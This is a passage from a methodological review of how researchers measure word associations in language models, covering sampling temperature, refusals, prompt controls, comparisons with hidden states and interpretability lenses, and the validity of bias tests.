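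Temperature hardly affected Qwen. At a temperature of 1, it responded to *beach* with *sand* all 100 times, compared with 47 per cent of people. A model that always gives the most popular response will score higher on typicality than a group of people who disagree with one another, so Qwen's high score doesn't mean it is more humanlike than people are. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more like one typical person, but they compared only three models, from different developers, so size is just one possible explanation.

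The kinds of words that came up were much more stable. For both people and models, rare cues tended to lead to more common words, and abstract cues to more concrete ones. Temperature had only small effects on how common the responses were relative to their cues, and almost none on how concrete they were. The one consistent difference from people was in how common the responses were. People's responses were on average about as common as the cues, while Qwen's were more than four times as common. A temperature change that would invalidate a study of how varied a model's responses are may therefore have little effect on a study of how concrete they are.

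A model may not run at the temperature a researcher requests. When Parikh repeated the census at a requested temperature of 0, only 58 of the 105 models gave noticeably less varied answers. The other 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. A few of these may not have changed because they already gave nearly the same answer every time. Even so, two models listed at the same temperature in a study may have run at different ones, so researchers should report how varied the answers were as well as the temperature they requested.

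### Separating refusals from answers

A model may refuse some cues more often than others, as with *uranium* in the energy study. Dropping the refusals from the analysis can create or hide a difference between target and control cues.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 requests with target cues and 100 with control cues, and counts the unpleasant words. The model answers every control request but declines some of the target ones. The declined requests would have led to neutral words in the first half of the table and to unpleasant words in the second half.

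| | Unpleasant words if it answered every request | Requests declined | Unpleasant words given | Share of valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference created: target cues | 30 | 40 | 30 | 50% |
| Difference created: control cues | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| Difference hidden: target cues | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Difference hidden: control cues | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) first estimates the probability that a model gives a valid answer, then separately estimates what it answers when it does. Both stages allow for differences between individual words.

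They used a version of the Implicit Association Test with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Each trial shows a word, such as *salary*, and two pairs of categories. In a congruent trial, the pairs follow the stereotype (male with career, female with family), and in an incongruent trial they are swapped. The correct choice for *salary* is whichever pair includes career, so gender should make no difference. The score is

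ΔP = P(correct | congruent, valid) − P(correct | incongruent, valid)

A positive score means the model made more mistakes when the pairs went against the stereotype. For careers, ΔP was 0.086 for Claude, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 words, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.026 to 0.173. It was 0.017 for Gemini and 0.004 for GPT-5, whose interval included zero. Claude and Gemini gave almost no invalid answers. GPT-5 gave five in every set of 80, whether the trials were congruent or incongruent, so there was no sign in the first stage that refusals explained the results.

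The second stage can't recover the missing answers. In the invented example, a two-stage analysis would report the refusals clearly but still give shares of 50 and 30 per cent. A simple further check is to count all the refusals first as unpleasant words and then as neutral ones. In the upper half of the table, this puts the target share anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, a range that includes the control share of 30. In the same check on GPT-5, the five missing answers could move either rate by about six percentage points, far more than the estimated ΔP of 0.4 points. The missing answers probably weren't all of one kind, but it is less certain that GPT-5's ΔP is close to zero than the narrow interval suggests.

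### A habit can be a stable property of the model

Defenders of the other two views can accept all this and still object to the conclusion. If a model gives the same response however the researcher words the request, formats the answer or sets the temperature, the response is a stable property of the model and not just of one prompt, even if it came from post-training.

There is good evidence that models have distinctive habits. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things like a random number, a favourite colour or a random city. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times it was given one English prompt for a number between 1 and 100. Bruckner also measured how far apart two sets of answers were, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two halves of one model's answers to the same prompt were typically 0.075 apart, while answers from two different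 models were 0.489 apart. The company running the model also made some difference. In 10 of 34 comparisons, two companies' copies of what should have been the same model differed by more than some pairs of different models did.

Bruckner describes these habits as robust to paraphrase but leaves a proper test of that to future work. The results so far show that a model answers the same prompt consistently, which the third view also predicts.

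Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for consistency across different questions. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant or how masculine a word is. Kriegmair and Wulff split the variation in the ratings into four parts: agreement among all the models, a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, its particular view of each word, and random noise. For example, a model shows a general tendency if it rates every word as more masculine than the other models do, and a particular view if it does so only for *knife*.

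These particular views made up 16.9 per cent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34 per cent for gender. A model's unusual ratings on one property were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other 13 than from another model's. Because the questions differ, this is stronger evidence for a stable property of the model than repeating one prompt would be. But the models only gave ratings, and the prompts all had a similar form. Kriegmair and Wulff say it is still unknown whether these differences persist in other contexts or predict other behaviour.

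### Controls for wording, order and format

Good controls change one part of the prompt while keeping the question the same. Repeating the original prompt is not a substitute. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study in which models ranked genes, found that answers could be very stable when each of two similar prompts was repeated and still differ between the two prompts.

The new wordings have to mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure. Parikh got *diamond* in 30 per cent of answers when he asked for a gemstone, and in 88 per cent when he asked an earlier group of 44 models for a precious stone. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. One model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and each rewrite had to keep the original meaning and constraints, read as natural English and differ in wording. The analysis then compared answers within 262 matched pairs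 of prompts, though its results cover only the rewrites tested.

Testing several wordings is better than testing two, because an effect can keep its direction while its size changes a lot. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far an assertive statement pushes a model towards an answer. The effect was positive for all three types of prompt but ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 percentage points. In a separate test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase cut the rate at which one model chose the suggested answer from 70.8 to 4.2 per cent. An association study should report the difference between target and control cues for each wording, as well as the average.

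Order matters most in forced choice. Suppose a model choosing between *copper* and *steam* for *brewery* picks whichever word comes first 95 times in 100. The researcher should present both orders equally often and report the results for each order separately, because the average of 50 per cent for each word would look like indifference. The same applies to labels such as A and B, and to the order of words in a long list.

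Format is also easy to vary. Parikh repeated the census without asking for one word and recorded the first answer in each reply. *Oak* still led, with 95 per cent, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to van Gogh. The models' surprisal scores in the two formats had a rank correlation of only 0.58, so the shared favourites were more stable than the differences between models. The reasoning setting is also worth varying. Of 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings, and average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits without reasoning.

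In the energy study, suppose the model gives more danger words in response to nuclear cues in each of ten wordings, with differences between 7 and 11 points, and the result holds in other formats and at other temperatures. The researcher could then call it a stable property of that model. If the difference is instead 40 points in two wordings and close to zero in the other eight, the finding applies only to those two wordings, although the average is about 8 points. Even the stable result is limited, because all of these prompts ask for an association. The model could handle such requests consistently without that pattern affecting how it explains a reactor or compares energy policies.

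## Do associations match a model's internal representations?

Even if the model in the energy study responds to *reactor* with *meltdown* about equally often in every wording and format, the counts don't show what happens inside the model between the cue and the response. When developers publish a model in full, researchers can investigate this by recording and even changing its hidden states.

### Four claims that one sentence can make

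"The model associates reactors with meltdowns" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for *reactor* | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the response | *Meltdown* makes up 13 per cent of valid responses | Response counts, with the prompt and settings |
| The responses share structure with the hidden states | Cues that draw similar responses to *reactor* also have similar hidden states | Both sets of similarities, for the same words |
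| A hidden state carries the association | The state at *reactor* contains information that points to *meltdown* | A method that reads the link from the state and also works on new cues |
| That state causes the response | Changing the state changes how often *meltdown* appears | An intervention inside the model, with controls |

Each claim is stronger than the one above it, and evidence for one does not establish the next. For instance, the hidden state at *reactor* might contain information about meltdowns that the model would use to write an essay but not to produce a one-word response.

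### How to compare responses with hidden states

Researchers can use representational similarity analysis to compare a model's word associations with its hidden states. They calculate how similar the response counts are for each pair of cue words, do the same for the hidden states, and correlate the two sets of similarities. The counts and hidden states can't be compared number by number because the counts have one number for each response word, while a hidden state has several thousand numbers with no labels.

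In an invented example, a model gives 14 responses to each of three cues.

| Cue | *hospital* | *patient* | *ship* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| *nurse* | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| *anchor* | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. The researcher multiplies the two cues' counts for each response, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two rows' lengths. (A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.) For *doctor* and *nurse*, this gives

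(8 × 6 + 6 × 8) ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.96

*Anchor* shares no responses with the other two cues, so its similarity to both is 0. The researcher then applies the same formula to the words' hidden states at one layer.

| Pair | Similarity of responses | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor* and *nurse* | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| *doctor* and *anchor* | 0 | 0.25 |
| *nurse* and *anchor* | 0 | 0.10 |

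The two columns have a correlation of 0.97, because both put *doctor* close to *nurse* and far from *anchor*. But the responses give both pairs with *anchor* a score of 0, even though *anchor* is closer to *doctor* than to *nurse* in the hidden states. A real study needs many more than three pairs.

### How closely the responses follow the hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues ran this analysis on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They used 5,000 common English nouns and collected about 12.5 million forced-choice trials and 5 million free-association trials. For each forced-choice cue, they randomly divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 sets of up to 16, so each noun appeared with the cue exactly once. Each task produced just over 600 usable responses per cue.

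The researchers recorded each noun's hidden state at every layer in four contexts. The first was a set of 50 sentences from web pages, and they averaged the noun's hidden states across these sentences. The other three were the question "What is the meaning of the word...?" and the instructions for each of the two tasks. A model's hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction, which makes all words look alike, so the researchers subtracted the average state before calculating similarities.

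For comparison, they took similarities from BERT and from FastText, an older system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word. They also calculated a consensus for each model, the average hidden-state similarity in the other seven. The table shows how well each source matched a model's own hidden states, averaged over models, layers and contexts.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with hidden-state similarities |
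|---|---|
| Consensus of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced-choice responses therefore share a fair amount of structure with the hidden states. Free association matched the hidden states no better than FastText did, and FastText contains no information about the model under test.

Schiekiera and colleagues point out that the forced-choice correlation is about 58 per cent as large as the consensus one. The gap is wider for shared variation, which is the square of the correlation. Forced choice accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in hidden-state similarity, and the consensus accounts for about 55 per cent.

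They propose using forced choice to study closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see. But the consensus result suggests that if a closed model resembles the open ones, a researcher could learn more about its internal similarities by averaging the hidden states of several open models than by testing the closed model itself.

### Why forced choice did better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how sparse free-association responses are. On average, a model gave only about 22 different words per cue, out of the 12,000 to 32,000 it used across all cues. Many pairs of cues, like *doctor* and *anchor* in the example, will share no responses and so score 0 whether they are slightly related or completely unrelated. In forced choice, a model picked about 610 of the same 4,999 nouns for each cue, so two cues would share about 75 picks by chance. Forced-choice data can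 therefore show whether two cues are slightly more or less alike than average.

Two further results fit this explanation. First, a word's five nearest neighbours (the words most similar to it) in the hidden states overlapped by 20 per cent with its five nearest in the forced-choice data and by 18 per cent with its five nearest in free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 29 per cent, while the overlap for free association was highest with five. Free association was therefore almost as good as forced choice at finding a word's closest neighbours, but much worse at ordering the rest. Second, compressing the counts, so that response words with similar patterns count as partly the same, improved the match for free association but made little difference to forced choice.

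Thin data may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The forced-choice prompt asked for the words "most similar or closely related" to the cue, while the free association prompt asked for associations in the order they came to mind. A task that asks for similarity should match hidden-state similarity better, even with equally dense data. The forced-choice task also took the model's most likely answer on the first attempt, while free association used random sampling. The study did not test these differences separately.

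The size of the gap also depended on the kind of noun. The correlation was about 0.3 higher for forced choice than for free association with nouns about thought, attributes and feelings, but only 0.10 to 0.15 higher with nouns for plants, animals and food. For quantities, both correlations were about 0.50. Free association is therefore likely to reveal least about hidden-state similarity when the cues are abstract words.

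### Which layer and which context

The forced-choice correlation averaged 0.35 when the hidden states came from ordinary sentences, 0.43 with the question about meaning, and 0.46 with either set of task instructions. For individual models, it ranged from 0.08 for Qwen2.5 in ordinary sentences to 0.55 for Gemma 2 in the forced-choice instructions. The match peaked about 30 per cent of the way through the model in the three contexts that single out the word, compared with about 72 per cent in ordinary sentences.

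One explanation is that averaging over 50 sentences mixes a word's different senses with the topics of the sentences. Much of the effect seems to come from how the model represents single words in each context, rather than from similarity between the prompts used to collect the responses and the hidden states. Forced-choice responses matched the hidden states from the free association instructions just as well as those from the forced-choice instructions. The consensus correlation, which doesn't use the model's responses, also rose from 0.57 in ordinary sentences to about 0.80 in the other contexts. A correlation between associations and hidden states means little unless the researcher states the layer and context.

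### What the responses add to a prediction from other models

A model's responses might match its hidden states simply because all these models organise common nouns in much the same way. To test this, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarity from FastText, BERT and the consensus, then added the model's own responses to see whether the predictions improved. They fitted the predictions on 80 per cent of the nouns and tested them on pairs drawn from the remaining 1,000.

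Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in similarity that the predictions explain. Adding a model's own forced-choice responses raised R² by 0.022 on average, and adding its free-association responses raised it by 0.002. So a model's own responses do contain information that the other models don't supply, but very little, and almost none in free association.

The reported averages are slightly inconsistent. R² rose from 0.569 without the responses to 0.587 with both tasks included. That gain of 0.018 is smaller than the gain from forced choice alone. An extra predictor can worsen predictions for words outside the fitted data, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. When Schiekiera and colleagues repeat the analysis in an appendix without subtracting the average hidden state, R² rises from 0.493 to 0.503, a gain of 0.010, although forced choice adds only 0.004 and free association about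 zero. They explain neither mismatch, in the paper or in an online summary that repeats the main figures. The gain from forced choice was positive for every model in both analyses, but it was much larger with the subtraction.

A few cases may also account for much of the average gain. The largest gain mentioned in the paper was 0.159, for Gemma 2 in ordinary sentences. If that figure is comparable with the others, this one combination of model and context, out of 32, accounts for more than a fifth of the average gain.

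Forced-choice data identify a model much more accurately than free-association data. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the eight models had produced the responses to a cue, using the cue's similarity to 1,000 other words. It was right 99.96 per cent of the time with forced choice and 58.7 per cent with free association, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The models therefore answer differently, but the difference could come from their habits in following instructions rather than from how they represent nouns.

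### From similar cues to one particular link

In the three-word example, *doctor* and *nurse* have a similarity of 0.96, but the model never gave either word in response to the other. Representational similarity analysis compares the cues' overall patterns of responses, so a high correlation does not show that the model contains a link from *doctor* to *nurse*. The correlation is also computed over many pairs (Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000), so it could be high even if the responses were badly wrong about the few pairs that interest a researcher.

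The forced-choice data are especially unsuitable for studying the link between two particular words. Each possible response appeared with a cue only once, so the result for *doctor* and *nurse* is a single yes or no that depends on which other words were in the set.

To show that a hidden state carries a particular association, a researcher needs to read the association from the state itself. One way is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some property from hidden states. For the energy study, the probe could use the state at each cue, before the model answers, to predict how often a danger word will follow. The researcher would train it on some cues and test it on others. The probe should also do better than one that uses FastText, because otherwise it may only have learned which English words relate to danger.

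Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a different way to read hidden states, the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change in the hidden state at one layer affects the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives

word scores = W × J × h

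Here h is the hidden state, J is the table of average effects, and W is the model's final step, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each token. The highest-scoring words are those the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model read a list of animals. After the first, *shark*, the highest-scoring words already included *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*. These look very much like associations, although the prompt was only a list of words. If readouts like this predicted the same model's free associations across many cues, that would be good evidence that its hidden states contain them.

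### Changing a hidden state to test the cause

Testing whether a hidden state causes a response requires an experiment that changes the state and measures the response. For *reactor* and *meltdown*, the researcher would find the direction that represents *meltdown*. A direction is a pattern across the numbers in a hidden state, and a state can contain more or less of it. The researcher would then remove only that direction while the model processes *reactor* in the association prompt, and count how often the model still responds with *meltdown*.

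Removing a random direction of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect. The reverse test would add the *meltdown* direction to the state at *turbine*. If the hidden state causes the response, removing the direction should make *meltdown* rarer after *reactor*, and adding it should make *meltdown* more common after *turbine*, while the random direction should have little effect. The layer also matters, because the last few layers mostly represent the next word. Adding the *meltdown* direction there could make the model produce *meltdown* after any cue, so the result would not show how the model represents *reactor*.

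Schiekiera and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave causal tests to future work. They propose altering hidden states and checking whether the similarities between cues shift as predicted.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with a different task. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The lens showed *Soccer* just before the answer. They swapped the amounts of the *Soccer* and *Rugby* directions in the hidden state, and the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this in 14 categories, choosing replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

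The task was not free association. The success of the swap is also not very surprising, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. Another experiment in the paper avoids this problem. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows *spider* in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging *spider* for *ant* changed the answer to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 per cent of cases across 50 such prompts. Here the swap changed the answer through a fact about the replacement, rather than just making the model output the replacement's name.

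A study of associations could use the same design. The researcher would replace the *reactor* direction with the *turbine* direction and check whether the model then gave the responses it normally gives to *turbine*.

### How much of a hidden state affects the answer

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which part of a hidden state matters for the model's answers. They split the state that represents a concept into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's lens part put that concept among the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent.

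This makes correlations with whole hidden states, such as those in Schiekiera and colleagues' study, hard to interpret. Most of the variation in those states may have little to do with which word the model gives. Free association could therefore closely match the small part that matters, despite its correlation of 0.18 with the whole, and the 0.43 for forced choice could come mostly from the rest. The two studies used different models, so this is only a possibility. Researchers could test it directly on open models by repeating the similarity analysis separately on each part.

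A hidden state can also contain information that doesn't affect a particular response. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. Replacing it with *French* changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, finding *meltdown* in the hidden state at *reactor* would not prove that it caused the response.

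Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic commissioned, he warns that the lens will miss some concepts and falsely detect others. He expects these errors to matter more in experiments that change hidden states, partly because removing a direction removes only part of the concept. So if a researcher removed the *meltdown* direction and the responses stayed the same, the hidden state might still have caused them.

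### What a missing response shows

If *accident* never appears among the responses to *turbine*, the model may still connect the two words. As with *orange* in the One-Word Census, another word may be the favourite answer. A model can represent *accident* while processing *turbine* and still respond *wind* every time.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides direct evidence that a model can fail to report something in its hidden states. Researchers added the direction for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models, detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even at the best layer and strength. The injected states may have been unlike natural ones, which could make them harder to report. In another experiment, models were told to think about a given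 word, such as *aquariums*, while writing an unrelated sentence. Their hidden states represented the word although the sentence did not mention it.

The same results are a reason not to rely on asking the model whether it associates turbines with accidents. Its answer would be another response to a prompt, and the model might not be able to report the hidden state the researcher is studying.

Even a readout from hidden states can miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts each new line at about the right place, so it must keep track of the length. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while the model did this. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. So neither an empty readout nor a missing response shows that the information is absent. The lens also detects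 only single tokens, so it could miss a concept like *fuel rod*.

### How a question can change what it measures

The line-length result also shows that a question can change what appears in the hidden states. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured this effect in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 conversations with each model and, after every turn, asked it to rate one of four states, such as how happy or sad it was, from 0 to 9. They also trained probes to measure the same four states from the model's hidden states.

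They compared each rating with the probe's score before and after the question. Where the two were positively and significantly related, the score before the question explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while the score afterwards explained 13.6 per cent. The question itself shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much, so the shift had little to do with emotion.

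These were ratings of moods, not word associations, but an association prompt is also a question. Taking a measurement beforehand is harder with an association prompt, because the cue arrives with the request. The closest substitute is the cue's hidden state in ordinary text, which was the context with the weakest match in Schiekiera and colleagues' study, at 0.35 for forced choice and 0.14 for free association. A match found inside an association prompt may therefore be weaker when the word appears elsewhere. These figures don't prove that the prompt changes the cue's representation, because averaging over 50 sentences could also have lowered them.

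Martorell and Bianchi also tested whether the hidden states cause the ratings. They added or removed the direction for each state, such as happiness, while the model gave its rating. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But in only 9 was the rating more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes. The ratings therefore seem to depend on the hidden states without measuring any one of them well.

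An experiment on associations could have the same problem. If removing a *danger* direction made *meltdown* a less common response to *reactor*, that would show that the direction affects the response. But if removing a *failure* or *heat* direction had the same effect, as it might, the result would not show that the model links reactors with danger in particular.

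## Do association scores agree with other measures and predict other behaviour?

Researchers usually can't see the hidden states of a commercial model, but they can compare its association scores with other scores and with its behaviour in other tasks. These comparisons test construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures.

### Three kinds of validity in one cue list

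Suppose the researcher in the energy study runs the same 40 cues on 30 models. Each model's score is its danger share for the nuclear cues minus its danger share for the controls. The researcher wants to know whether the score measures how closely each model connects nuclear power with danger.

A second list of nuclear cues, such as *plutonium* and *cooling tower*, should rank the models in much the same order as the first (convergent validity), and a list of gardening cues should rank them differently (discriminant validity). The score should also predict behaviour in a task that the researcher did not use to build it (predictive validity), such as dividing 100 safety inspections between a nuclear and a gas power station with similar records.

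| What the researcher compares with the nuclear score | Invented correlation across 30 models |
|---|---|
| Score from the second nuclear list | 0.8 |
| Score from the gardening list | 0.1 |
| Inspections given to the nuclear station | 0.5 |

These would be good results. If the gardening correlation were also 0.8, the nuclear score would probably reflect something more general. The control cues could be the cause, because a model that gives very few danger words to *coal* and *turbine* will score high on any list that uses them as controls. With 30 models, the 95 per cent interval for the third correlation is wide, from about 0.17 to 0.73.

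A researcher with only one model can instead check whether the cues with the highest danger shares also lead to the most cautious advice. The association and advice tasks need separate conversations, unlike the tasks in Bai and colleagues' test of decisions, which shared one.

The score should also predict better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as human association norms. If those norms predict the inspections just as well, the model's own responses don't improve the prediction.

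### When signs of the same group disagree

The largest of these tests concerns demographic probing, in which a researcher adds a sign of the user's race or gender to a request and checks whether the answer changes. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different signs of the same group lead to the same conclusion. They sent Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether some treatment was illegal. The right answer never depended on race or gender, and the models had to reply with yes, no or a number.

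They signalled race in four ways: a note giving the user's first name, a request rewritten in African American English, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and a note stating the user's race. They signalled gender in the same ways, except for dialect. For each prompt, they measured how much adding the signal changed the model's answer, then correlated these changes across prompts. The table gives the approximate averages for race.

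| Signs of the same racial group | Correlation between shifts |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other kinds of sign | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of sign | 0.49 |

The 0.99 for names looks like excellent convergent validity, but the shifts for Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from adding a note with a name, whichever group the name suggests. Across all the signs, different groups with the same kind of sign had a correlation of 0.98, while the same group with different kinds had only 0.66. (All the shifts subtract the same baseline answers, which pushes every correlation up somewhat.)

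The direction of the bias also varied with the sign used. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model for race, and eight of the nine for gender, at least two signs gave opposite directions, with 95 per cent intervals that didn't overlap. An audit that used one sign would have given a different direction from the majority of signs in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced differences close to zero, so some of the reversals may be between very small effects.

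Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the signs differ in strength. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered Black 99 per cent of the time when the user stated that identity, but only 10 per cent of the time from dialect and less than 2 per cent from earlier conversations. Second, each sign changes other things about the prompt. The kind of sign accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in reading difficulty, which predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It must have been responding to something about the language without identifying the group, at least when asked.

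The numbers don't apply to word association. These signs give the model information about the user, and the outcome is advice to that user. A cue in a word association test names the topic and gives no information about the user, so the 0.49 for dialect doesn't indicate how well two lists of nuclear cues would agree.

Both explanations apply here too. *Fallout* and *isotope* both stand for nuclear power, but *fallout* also means the bad consequences of something, which could raise its danger share. A cue can also be a weak sign of its topic. For example, the model might treat *core* as a word about apples. A researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation what topic each cue suggests, and report the scores for different kinds of cue separately. Bai and colleagues' results for race show why separate reporting matters, since colour words produced much higher scores than names.

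### A score from probabilities that predicts ratings

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, report more encouraging results for a score that uses a model's probabilities. RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. It places a word in a short template, such as "These words are associated: reactor and", and reads the probability that each word on a fixed list comes next. It then divides each probability by the total for the list:

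RPAM score = P(listed word | template) ÷ sum of P over all listed words

Suppose the list has four words, and the model gives *accident* a probability of 0.004, *disaster* 0.003, *sunrise* 0.002 and *gift* 0.001. Dividing each probability by the total, 0.010, gives scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. To measure how pleasant *reactor* is, the researcher subtracts the average score for the unpleasant words (0.35) from the average for the pleasant ones (0.15), which gives −0.20. As in a forced choice, the score compares only words that the researcher supplied. Their combined probability is 1 per cent, so the model would rarely produce any of them.

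Hodel and colleagues tested GPT-2, Mistral 7B and its assistant version. They first ran ten tests based on research with people, including tests of gender and race. RPAM found the human association in every test for all three models. But people show an association in all ten tests, so these tests can't show whether RPAM also finds associations that aren't there.

RPAM's correlation with human ratings of word relatedness was 0.78 for the Mistral assistant, 0.65 for the base Mistral and 0.57 for GPT-2. Its correlation with ratings of word pleasantness was about 0.7 for all three models.

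The last comparison was with text the models generated. The Mistral assistant rated how pleasant 398 words were, and the other two models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The GPT-2 used here had extra training on film reviews. The table also shows how well human ratings of the same words and reviews matched the models' output.

| Model and task | Match with RPAM | Match with human ratings |
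|---|---|---|
| Mistral assistant, pleasantness of words (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral, film reviews (F1 score) | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2, film reviews (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An F1 score measures how well two sets of labels agree, and random guessing would score 0.5 here. RPAM clearly predicts what these models generate, but in the two Mistral tests the human ratings predict it better. For example, a table of human ratings from 1986 can predict how the Mistral assistant would rate a word better than the model's own association score can. It would be more useful to test whether RPAM predicts the words on which the model and people disagree.

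The study doesn't show that RPAM predicts social bias in generated text, because these words and reviews mostly have nothing to do with social groups. Hodel and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as evidence that such scores can predict biased behaviour.

The choice of template also mattered. On GPT-2, the correlation with ratings of relatedness was 0.57 with the template for single words and 0.74 with the one for longer phrases. An earlier method had reached 0.66, so RPAM beat it only with the template for phrases. Hodel and colleagues chose their templates partly by how well GPT-2 did on the same ratings and the same ten tests, which makes the GPT-2 results look better than they would on new data. The Mistral results are more convincing in this respect.

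All three models are old. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and the Mistral models in 2023. Much larger assistants with far more post-training have since replaced them.

### Why two tests of the same bias can conflict

A model may pair *John* with *surgeon* and *Emily* with *nurse* almost every time, then give equally good CVs from men and women the same score. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) starts from a conflict like this between two published studies. Its framework, EcoLevels, sorts bias tests into three levels. The energy study could include a test at each level.

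| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Association | Give the first word that comes to mind for *reactor* |
| Decision in a set task | Choose which of two power stations inspectors should visit first |
| Naturalistic output | Draft a letter to residents about a planned nuclear power station |

On this account, the results from pairing names with jobs and scoring CVs are compatible. The pairing task tests whether the model links jobs with genders, while CV scoring tests whether it puts some applicants at a disadvantage. A model can make those links without disadvantaging applicants, perhaps because its developer trained it to treat CVs fairly but paid no attention to lists of names.

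EcoLevels also suggests that a result should generalise when the test resembles the behaviour of interest, which psychologists call ecological validity, and when the two are equally specific. Morehouse and colleagues cite a study of how people judged a case of workplace discrimination over hair, in which attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted judgements better than general attitudes to Black people did. By the same logic, a model's associations between danger words and *reactor* and *coolant* should predict its advice about running a reactor better than its advice about energy policy.

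Morehouse and colleagues make several predictions but do not test them. They expect tests of similar biases to agree more within a level than between levels. They also expect naturalistic tests to differ most between models, because developers train against bias in different ways. They expect those tests to show weaker bias where developers have worked hardest, as with race and gender in hiring, and stronger bias about groups that get less attention, such as disabled people.

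Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that measures at the same level can still disagree. All their prompts asked for advice, with the same questions and answer formats, but the conclusions changed depending on how the prompts signalled race. Two association tests with different cue lists can conflict in the same way.

### Moderation errors

Content moderation provides a practical outcome against which to test associations. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that a model flags as toxic. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged the comment "Yes you are." when it appeared alone.

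Researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B who was most likely to have written each comment and in what situation. They then measured how much closer the imagined situation was to topics such as politics than the original comment was. In all three models, the shift towards debate, conspiracy and politics was larger for comments the model had wrongly flagged than for those it had correctly passed.

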